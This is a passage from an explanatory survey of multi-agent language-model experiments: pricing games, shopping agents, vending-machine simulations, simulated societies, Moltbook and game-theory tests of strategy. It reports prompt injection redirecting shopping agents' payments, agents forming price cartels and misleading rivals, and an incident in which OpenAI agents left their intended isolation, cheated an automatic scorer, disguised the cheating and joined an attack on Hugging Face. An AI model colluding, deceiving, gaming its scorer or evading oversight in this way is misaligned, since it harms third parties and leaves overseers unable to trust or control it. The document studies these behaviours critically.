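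The published experiments cover only part of this design. In Fish and colleagues' tests without a rival, GPT-4 settled near the most profitable price in all three runs, so it does not overprice in general. Under their demand formula, the most profitable price for a single seller is about 1.80, almost exactly the average that GPT-5.2 charged against a copy of itself. An agent that ignored its rival could produce the same supracompetitive price.

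GPT-4 agents with the profitability version charged less when their rival had the undercutting version than when it had the profitability version too. This rules out a fixed mark-up, but it doesn't show that the agents considered punishment, since a seller reacting only to current prices would do the same.

Keppo and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed-price rival when they paired the patient agent with a Q-learner that had stopped learning. The average price ended up only 2% above the competitive level. If the patient agent had charged 22% above that level out of habit, the average would have been about 11% above it, even with the rival at the competitive price. The agent therefore seems to have lowered its price. But a Q-learner that has stopped learning may still set its price based on earlier prices, so it is not a true fixed-price rival.

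### Agents that shop

Agents can also act for buyers, whose choices determine whether sellers have anything to gain by cutting prices. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated markets for Mexican food and for building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and features, received offers and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and scored purchases by

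utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the requested items. When the program supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility in the food market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

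Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but in the contractor market GPT-4.1 chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models.

The selection rates alone do not show how much customers lost, because a customer who takes the first offer loses nothing if later ones are no better. The bias could still weaken competition. If shop A offers 60 and the customer's agent stops looking before shop B offers 59, B gains nothing from its lower price. The experiment did not test whether sellers would learn this, because neither side adapted to earlier sales.

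Businesses could write descriptions meant to manipulate customers' agents, using fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

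### Price agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can exchange emails, goods and money with the others. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt includes a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Competition is therefore part of the instructions, but price-fixing is only one way to respond to it.

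In a February 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The machines' drinks cost $1.50 each, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who summarises a TechCrunch article. Sol's price cut is the same move as charging 59 in the example with two shops. It is better evidence of strategy than a high price would be, because Sol persuaded its rivals to keep their prices up before undercutting them. But this is only one incident, and the agents may not have needed an agreement to charge high prices, since those in Fish and colleagues' study did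 so without talking.

TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 in that round. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead names Opus 5 as the winner, with an average of $11,182. That figure comes from a separate test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model runs its business without rival agents and Andon Labs averages five runs per model.

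Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Even allowing for that, Andon Labs found that it sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

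## What happens when agent societies run for days or weeks?

Each agent in Vending-Bench Arena ran one business, and its bank balance measured its success. Agents in a simulated society can do many things, and no single score sums up the result. Smallville ran for two simulated days. Later projects have had more agents, laws that the agents can change, and runs of up to 15 real days. In a long run, small accidents can add up to large differences. There is also so much text that anyone who searches it will probably find something remarkable.

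### Jobs, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the start-up Altera put hundreds of agents into the computer game Minecraft. They claimed that the agents took up specialised jobs, obeyed and changed laws, and spread a religion. The runs were short for a project about "AI civilization". The experiments on jobs and laws lasted 20 minutes each, the one on religion two and a half hours, and the longest run a little over four hours.

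In the experiment on jobs, 30 agents with the same personality started in the same village. Every few seconds, the program gave each agent the village's goal and information about what the others were doing, then prompted it to set its own goal. GPT-4o inferred each agent's job, such as farmer or guard, from several consecutive goals. The agents took up different jobs and mostly kept them. When Ahn and colleagues removed the social module, which tracks what other agents are doing, the agents chose similar jobs and did not stick to them.

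This comparison suggests that agents specialised because they could see what others were doing. It is less surprising that they kept their jobs, because the prompt told each agent to keep its current goal unless it had already achieved it. The researchers also gave every agent starting memories of a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and some farmland. Villages with a military goal produced scouts and strategists, while villages with an artistic goal produced curators and collectors.

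In the experiment on laws, 25 agents had to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest at regular intervals. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through the run the citizens voted on amendments. In one run with campaigners against taxes, the tax rate fell from 20% to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. One campaigner's description already included a target rate of around 5–10%, so the citizens did not come up with the new rate themselves.

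In another version, the researchers kept the law fixed while the campaigning continued, and payments stayed the same. This means the campaigners affected payments only by changing the written law. The program gave every agent its text, so obeying the law is hard to distinguish from following an instruction in a prompt.

The evidence about religion comes from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and were described as determined to convert others. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups grew throughout the run.

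This measure counted an agent as a convert even if it told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster, and an agent that talked about dinner could count as an indirect convert. Agents could not lose the status, so the number of converts could never fall. The run shows that the priests' vocabulary spread, as news of the party did in Smallville, but it does not show that other agents adopted a belief. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on human writing cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money arise from nothing.

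### Five worlds with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five worlds of ten agents for up to 15 days. Each world had more than 40 locations, including a town hall and a library, and its weather followed New York's. The agents could read the news, search the internet and choose from over 120 tools, meaning actions the program carries out for them, such as sending a message or publishing a blog post. They could also propose laws, which passed with the support of 70% of agents.

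All five worlds had the same ten characters, roles and rules. Four worlds each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

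Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals for the single-model worlds come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. Press accounts such as Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) repeat them. Akkil and colleagues confirm the total of zero for Claude and the numbers of survivors, but they count 237 crimes in the mixed world, while the company's post gives 352. The reason for the gap is unclear.

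The reported timing of the collapses is approximately right. According to the post, the GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they neglected their own survival. The Grok world reportedly ended within four days, but the paper's daily log lists new violations on the sixth calendar date, so it probably lasted slightly longer.

The Gemini world had the most crimes partly because it lasted the longest of the violent worlds. It averaged about 46 crimes a day over 15 days, and the Grok world averaged about the same over four days. A world can also look peaceful because its agents die early, as the GPT-5-mini world does.

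To find deceptions, Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious statements in the logs, then checked them against the records. Most of the confirmed cases were agents that claimed to have no money left while they still had some. The Claude world had the most, although it had no crimes. But a false claim sent to five agents counted five times, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. (Eleven of the 29 are not in the table, because they belonged to experiments in which agents had openly agreed to spread false claims.)

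### What the prompts and tools made likely

Every agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and its prompt included a warning in capital letters that it would die at 0%. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who should get a grant. They could also steal up to ten credits at once. The survival figures therefore depend on how well a model managed its credits, and the need for credits gave agents a reason to steal and to lie about being poor.

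Agents also had a need for influence. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description restricted its use to agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model playing a character may read this as a suggestion as well as a warning. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The crime counts show how models responded to the options they were given, not how often they would look for ways to do harm.

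The agents' roles also influenced their behaviour. The prompt for Anchor, the conflict mediator, called complacency the enemy and recommended physical confrontations. In the Grok world, Anchor hit back at another agent on the first day and shouted "punch the complacency out!" Flora, the resource strategist, had instructions to propose taxes and make inaction expensive. In the Claude world, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day. Mira, the behaviour analyst, had instructions to run social experiments on other agents. Mira later tested whether public messages could manipulate the human operators. This only extended the role from agents to humans, although the company's post presents it as a surprise.

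The study's most interesting result is that the models acted on different parts of the same prompts, with Claude's agents passing laws and Grok's agents throwing punches.

The voting rules may partly explain even the Claude world's unusual harmony. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, including its author, so it needed only six other supporters. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting usually stopped at that point, so up to three opponents of each proposal may not have had their votes recorded. The agents may also have been too agreeable, like Smallville's residents.

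### What one run per world can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times. They say that the general outcome was always the same, but they report figures for only one run of each, which they chose as representative. The difference between two single runs has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the model + difference due to chance

With only one run per model, nobody can estimate how much results vary between runs of the same model. That variation can be large, as it was with Claude in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. The ten agents in a world do not count as ten separate tests, because one punch can start a long chain of retaliation.

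The published runs show that these outcomes are possible with these models and prompts. If the repeated runs did agree, chance alone is unlikely to explain a contrast as large as the one between Claude and Grok. But the exact figures don't support a ranking of models, as Akkil and colleagues say, and they used several companies' cheaper models rather than their strongest.

Some accounts claim more than the paper does. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. That does not fit the Grok world, where the first punches came within hours of the start and the first theft little more than an hour later.

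### Bad influences in the mixed world

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Their main example is Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, the Gemini agent Flora repeatedly set fire to Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, the only violations by either Claude agent in 8,168 actions.

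For Kade alone, the difference between the worlds could be due to chance. An agent with Kade's violation rate in the mixed world, 3 in 4,122 actions, would commit none in 1,826 actions about 26% of the time. None of the other nine agents in the Claude world committed any either, which makes chance less likely. The company's post suggests that Kade had learned new norms, but all three of its violations were aimed at the agent that had burned its home, and retaliation explains them without any change in norms. Adding a single scripted arsonist to a world of Claude agents would help separate the two explanations. If Claude agents pick up their neighbours' norms, they should also start to steal from agents that have done them no harm.

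Being in the mixed world may have restrained other agents. Violations made up 4.6% of actions in the Grok world, but only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to better-behaved neighbours. The Grok agents in the mixed world also had fewer violent partners to retaliate against, and they held only three of the ten roles.

Akkil and colleagues also conclude that violation rates follow the model rather than the role, but their figures make this doubtful. In the mixed world, violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's, although all three agents ran on Gemini.

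Reports disagree about the setting of the study's best-known story, in which Mira and Flora became a couple and Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal. alphai.cz (2026) places the couple in the Gemini world, while Emergence AI describes the vote without naming a world. All five worlds used the same characters, including Mira and Flora. The vote probably took place in the mixed world, since all ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds, nobody voted in the GPT-5-mini world, and the Grok world ended too early for behaviour that the company says appeared only after weeks. Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini in the mixed world, which may have caused the confusion. The story could also come from a run without published figures.

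### The company's recommendation

Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models, but concludes in the same post that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a basic layer of future AI systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program cannot do certain things. The study did not test this conclusion, since no world had such a safeguard. Angelo describes the company as an enterprise AI start-up, so it may benefit if businesses decide that models' built-in safeguards are not enough.

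But the engineering argument doesn't depend on the experiment. If the program blocks every attempt to set a building on fire, no agent can commit arson, however its model was trained. Akkil and colleagues recommend such limits as one of several layers of protection.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, but for AI agents. Unlike Emergence World, whose agents were all characters written by one team, it has no single author. Many of its agents also work as assistants or write code for their owners. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) lists over 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so more than a million of the agents had never written a post.

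Agents on the site soon formed thousands of topic groups and wrote about their tasks, about being observed and about their owners, whom they called "my human". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites studies that found similarities with human communities, such as a few agents accounting for much of the activity. It also cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social systems.

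Such inequality is weak evidence of social behaviour. If a site shows popular posts first, readers who upvote whatever they see will make those posts more popular, even if they never respond to one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents produced something that only looked like social media, without sustained exchanges, or interacted in ways that differ sharply from human conversation.

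Researchers also disagree about how much people were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users. But according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), reports at the time implied that the site had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person controlled an account. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed account checks to run large spam campaigns.

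Even a post that an agent writes by itself may reflect its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners write files that set out an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. A person can therefore influence a post in at least three ways:

- by writing it and publishing it through the agent's account
- by telling the agent to post about a certain subject
- by giving the agent a personality and general instructions weeks earlier

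Sorting posts into "human" and "autonomous" hides the third kind of influence, which can affect everything an agent writes. Comparing agents that differ only in their instructions measures this influence better. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used a similar design, with agents that differed in personality, model and rules. One set of rules included "FULL autonomy" but also a preference for engaging over staying silent, so an agent that posts a great deal under these rules is doing what its owner asked.

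### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. It meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents communicated and began to work together, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the start of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the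 attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives a figure of more than 70,000 messages.

One agent started the board after deciding it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 others posted within a few hours, and the group soon found a way to cheat that worked on all the exercises. The agents then spent days trying to make the cheating look like honest work, dividing the effort among themselves. The agent that had started the board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the research. Some agents ended their own attempts early so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked.

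Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that would help the group. Agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. These motives come from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Such reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, and it fits what the agents did over several days.

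The incident meets the definition of emergent behaviour more clearly than most of the simulations do. No prompt gave the agents a community, a shared goal or a tool for communicating, and working together went against the design of the test. Their behaviour also looks strategic, because they chose actions for their expected effect on the scorer and ran tests to learn more about it. However, the exercises did ask them to break into computer systems, so the skills and the general idea of an attack were already part of the task.

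The collaboration may not have been new, however. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If using a board helped them earn rewards, training may have strengthened the habit. One internal OpenAI model also accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Hundreds of copies of one model facing the same obstacle are likely to favour the same ideas, which makes it easier for them to agree on a plan.

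### Length, human influence and replication

| Case | Length | What people supplied | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | 20 minutes to just over 4 hours | Goals, tax campaigners and priests | 3 or 4 per version for jobs and taxes, 1 for religion |
| Emergence World | Up to 15 days | Roles, needs, laws and tools for crime | Several, with figures for 1 per world |
| Moltbook | Open since January 2026 | Each agent's instructions and an unknown share of the posts | None |
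| OpenAI incident | 7 to 13 July 2026 (the period investigated) | Security exercises and an automatic scorer | None |

The shortest of these studies has the best controls. Each run took 20 minutes, so Ahn and colleagues could remove the social module or freeze the law and run the village again. Nobody can rerun Moltbook with the owners' instructions removed. Investigators could read roughly 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, but they had no comparison group of agents without a message board, so they could not measure how much the collaboration added.

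Emergence World could have included more repeats without using more computing. Akkil and colleagues report that the differences between the worlds were visible within the first week. If so, two one-week runs of each world would have used about as much computing as one 15-day run, and five three-day runs would have been enough to test whether Grok's agents always start fighting on the first evening.

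## How can strategy be told apart from imitation of familiar patterns?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face looked strategic because they ran tests on the scorer and acted on the results. Most simulations offer weaker evidence because their agents play games described in the models' training text, which includes decades of analysis of the prisoner's dilemma and many stories of bargaining and betrayal. A model that has learned what usually comes next in such texts will often make the same move as one that works out what each move will earn. If a partner defects, for example, both will probably defect in return.

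Researchers can tell strategy from imitation only in situations where the two would produce different behaviour. To do so, they have to change something that would affect a strategist but not an imitator, or the reverse.

### A game that may end soon

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner that plays grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Always cooperating and always defecting earn the same totals as they did against tit-for-tat there. If *w* is again the chance of another round, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when

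*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |

An agent that responds to incentives should cooperate with this partner when *w* is 0.9 and defect when it is 0.25, while one that recites tit-for-tat will start by cooperating in both cases.

The model may also have read this theorem, or at least picked up the idea that short games favour defection. Changing the payoffs as well makes the test harder. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, the threshold would drop to 1/3. When *w* is 0.4, the agent should therefore cooperate in the version with 4 points and defect in the version with 5. A vague rule about short games gives the same answer in both versions. A model that remembers the formula and applies it correctly to new numbers would still pass, and people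 disagree about whether that counts as strategy.

### Tournaments with long and short futures

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of them started with 24 players: two copies each of ten scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies each of an agent from Google and one from OpenAI. Everyone played everyone else, and then the program adjusted the number of copies of each strategy:

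new copies ≈ old copies × (own score per move / average score per move)²

The new population then played again, for five phases in total. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. The agent had to maximise its score and wrote down its reasons before choosing a move. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
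|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini almost entirely stopped cooperating in a tournament where matches were likely to end soon enough for defection to score better. It grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini never cooperated after the first round of a match. The mix of opponents cannot explain its switch, because it also defected in the first round of nearly every match, when it had no information about its opponent.

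GPT-4o-mini played much like an agent reciting a familiar pattern. After mutual cooperation, it cooperated again at least 99% of the time in all three tournaments. After it cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated again 16%, 19% and 17% of the time. Matches in the last tournament had an expected length of only 1.33 rounds, so opponents had few chances to provoke it. This could explain its 95.7% cooperation rate there, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a collapse into pure cooperation. The same fixed rule could have produced its behaviour in all three tournaments.

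Each tournament ran only once, and none used a value of *w* between 0.75 and 0.25, so the results do not show whether Gemini switches near the theoretical threshold.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the models' different styles are evidence against memorisation, since the models were presumably all trained on the same literature. In a tournament with three language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after being exploited, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. But models with different training could learn different habits from the same texts. GPT-4o-mini kept its style even when that style was driving it to extinction.

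They also argue that random endings and language-model opponents create situations that no training text covers. This rules out a memorised sequence of moves, but not a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, which needs only the opponent's last move and works against anyone. The dispute over the naming game raised the same problem.

### Which changes should matter

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured strategies more directly. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move, and 50 times for its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The prompt labelled the moves L and R and did not name the game.

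The chance of another round was set at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not react to the changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as this chance fell, though in different situations. For example, Gemini cooperated less in its opening move, and GPT-5 did so after mutual defection.

Yet Llama's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at all four values of *w*, while neither Gemini's nor GPT-5's was an equilibrium at any of them. Llama always played grim trigger, which is in equilibrium with itself whenever *w* is at least 0.5. A test for equilibrium play can therefore pass a model that follows a fixed habit and fail one that adapts. The lowest value tested was 0.5, so Llama never faced a case in which its habit would have been a mistake.

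The range of *w* tested also helps explain why studies disagree. Tewolde and colleagues found almost no effect in repeated play, but they varied *w* only between 0.7 and 0.9. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a donation game and varied the discount factor over a much wider range. This factor sets how much the next round's points count compared with this round's, and it plays the same role in the equations as *w*. Most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more when the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99.

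Researchers also have to check that the agents knew about the change. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that described a game with a known maximum of 15 rounds, where theory predicts defection throughout. The prompts never mentioned the maximum, so the models' cooperation rate of around 90% did not contradict the theory.

A known last round is a simpler test, because defecting in that round is best whatever the partner does. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. The other four models cooperated to the end.

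### New stories and new payoffs

If an agent bases its choice on the payoffs, the choice should stay the same when only the story around the game changes. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five stories, including a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends. They ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the table, *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector.

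| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response | GPT-4's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | Do the opposite of the other player | Defect |
| Stag hunt | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | Do the same as the other player | Cooperate |
| Harmony game | *R* > *T* > *S* > *P* | Cooperate | Cooperate |

GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story, GPT-4 mainly to the game, and Llama 2 to both. But when the story was about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in every game. It often cited a lasting friendship as a reason, although the rules excluded one.

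In snowdrift and the stag hunt, a change of behaviour between stories may be strategic, because the best move depends on what the other player will do and a strategist could reasonably expect more cooperation from a friend than from a rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more points whatever the friend does, so GPT-4's behaviour there is better evidence of imitation.

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 sorts games crudely into two groups. But its usual choices in the four games are also the best responses to a partner who always cooperates, and a player who picked whichever move could earn the largest payoff in the table would make the same choices. Four games are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

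Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs of a repeated game in small steps. A player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, *x* for mutual defection, 10 + *x* for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. By the formula above, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if *w* is at least *x*/10. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy for every *x* from 0 to 9. The other models generally cooperated less as *x* rose, and GPT-5 went from a forgiving strategy to almost always defecting.

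They also added single sentences to the original prompt, which already said that the reward was the total number of points. After the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost all the time, which is a poor way to maximise points over several rounds against a partner that retaliates. These three models seem to have reacted to the sentence's selfish tone. GPT-5 and Llama kept basing their moves on what the partner had done.

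Some changes to the payoffs, such as multiplying them all by ten, should not affect an agent that just wants more points, because its incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this at ten scales in five languages and, according to its title, found that scaling did affect cooperation.

A strategist must also notice what the other player stands to gain. In matching pennies, Row wins if the two players' choices match, and Column wins if they differ. If Row's prize for matching on one option goes up, Column should choose that option less often. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Qwen3.8 played Column and had to answer immediately. It still chose that option 56% of the time when Row's prize was raised and 52% when it was raised further. Gemma 4 adapted partway, choosing it 33% and 29% of the time. When the models could reason first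 and the payoffs favoured one action, twelve rewordings of the prompt made little difference. A model's behaviour when it must answer immediately may therefore be a poor guide to how it plays when it can reason first.

### Unfamiliar opponents

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models also matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in tournament play. But the literature covers these opponents more thoroughly than any others, and tit-for-tat was already a good reply to many of them.

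An unusual opponent is more informative than a familiar one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes, among its 13 scripted players, one that always does the opposite of the agent's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always defects against this player earns 5 points a round once the pattern is established, while an agent using tit-for-tat cycles through 0, 1, 5 and 3 points, averaging 2.25. Always defecting is the wrong policy against tit-for-tat in a long game, so an agent that plays well against both opponents must have adapted to them. It could still have learned a general habit of repeating moves that scored well, which requires no understanding of what the opponent is doing.

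Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek in 50 games against each of five scripted opponents. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and listed the last ten rounds, but did not name the game or the opponent's strategy. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model usually learned to defect. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. An agent imitating tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating, because tit-for-tat defects only after the opponent does.

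The model did badly against tit-for-tat, often getting stuck in mutual defection and inferring that its opponent always defects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that this inference is not always a mistake, since different opponents can produce the same ten-round history. After ten rounds of mutual defection, nothing in the prompt distinguishes tit-for-tat from constant defection.

A strategist could find out by cooperating once. Suppose the model thinks that the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability *q*.

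| Opponent | Keep defecting | Cooperate once, then continue only if the opponent responds |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 | 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 |
| Always defects | 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 | 0.7 × 1/0.3 ≈ 2.3 |

The experiment gains about 3.7 points if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and loses 1 if it does not, so it is worthwhile if *q*, the probability that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, is above about 0.21. Giving up points to learn about an opponent is hard to explain as a reply to the opponent's last move.

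### Withholding information

Another way to test an agent is to remove information that its supposed strategy needs. If its play stays the same, it was not using that information. Riedl's agents were told to think about what others might guess, but they had little to go on except the group's feedback. The instruction may have changed their style of guessing rather than helped them model one another. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, cooperation increased less when donors saw less of their partners' history, so that history did influence donors.

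Removing information makes a prompt shorter or stranger, which may itself change behaviour, so it is often better to vary two facts separately. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, used this method to study why models cooperate with copies of themselves. A model might favour its own kind, or it might reason that a copy will make the same choice, so that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation. In their experiments, seven frontier models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Cooperation therefore depended on the expected match rather than the partner's identity.

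### Does the move fit the forecast?

An agent that anticipates its opponent should choose a move that suits its forecast. Researchers can ask for the forecast first and then check. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) counts an action *a* as consistent if it gives the highest expected payoff

Σ *p*ⱼ × *u*(*a*, *b*ⱼ)

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the opponent's action *b*ⱼ, and *u* is the model's payoff.

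In the battle of the sexes, suppose the football fan gets 10 points if both players choose football, 7 if both choose ballet, and none if they choose differently. If the fan predicts a 40% chance that the other player will choose football, then football has an expected payoff of 4 points and ballet 4.2, so only ballet fits the forecast. Checking a player's choice against its forecast is useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defecting has the higher payoff whatever the player predicts.

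Researchers should not assume that a model will act on its predictions. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternation but did not act on it. Payne required the leaders in his nuclear crisis simulation to explain any gap between their forecast of the opponent and their own action. These explanations give researchers more text to analyse, but a fluent model can justify almost any gap.

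*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models in games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. It compared their moves with the best response to the belief the model had stated, and with the best response to the belief it should have held if everyone played an equilibrium. The moves fitted both about equally well. Models were also no more likely to follow their stated beliefs when those beliefs were more accurate. The study reports how often a move would fit by chance, which is necessary when there are only a few moves to choose from.

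A good fit between the forecast and the move still has two possible explanations. The model may have used the forecast to choose the move, or it may have already favoured the move and written a forecast to match. Replacing the forecast in the prompt with a different one would help tell these apart. If the model then changes its move to suit the new forecast, the forecast influences the choice, though the model may only be keeping its text coherent.

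### What written reasons can show

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected 31,949 written explanations, one for each move. Two language models classified a 10% sample. Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in about 95% of its explanations and OpenAI's models in about 76%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini mentioned this in 146 of 148 cases and GPT-4o-mini in only 3 of 10.

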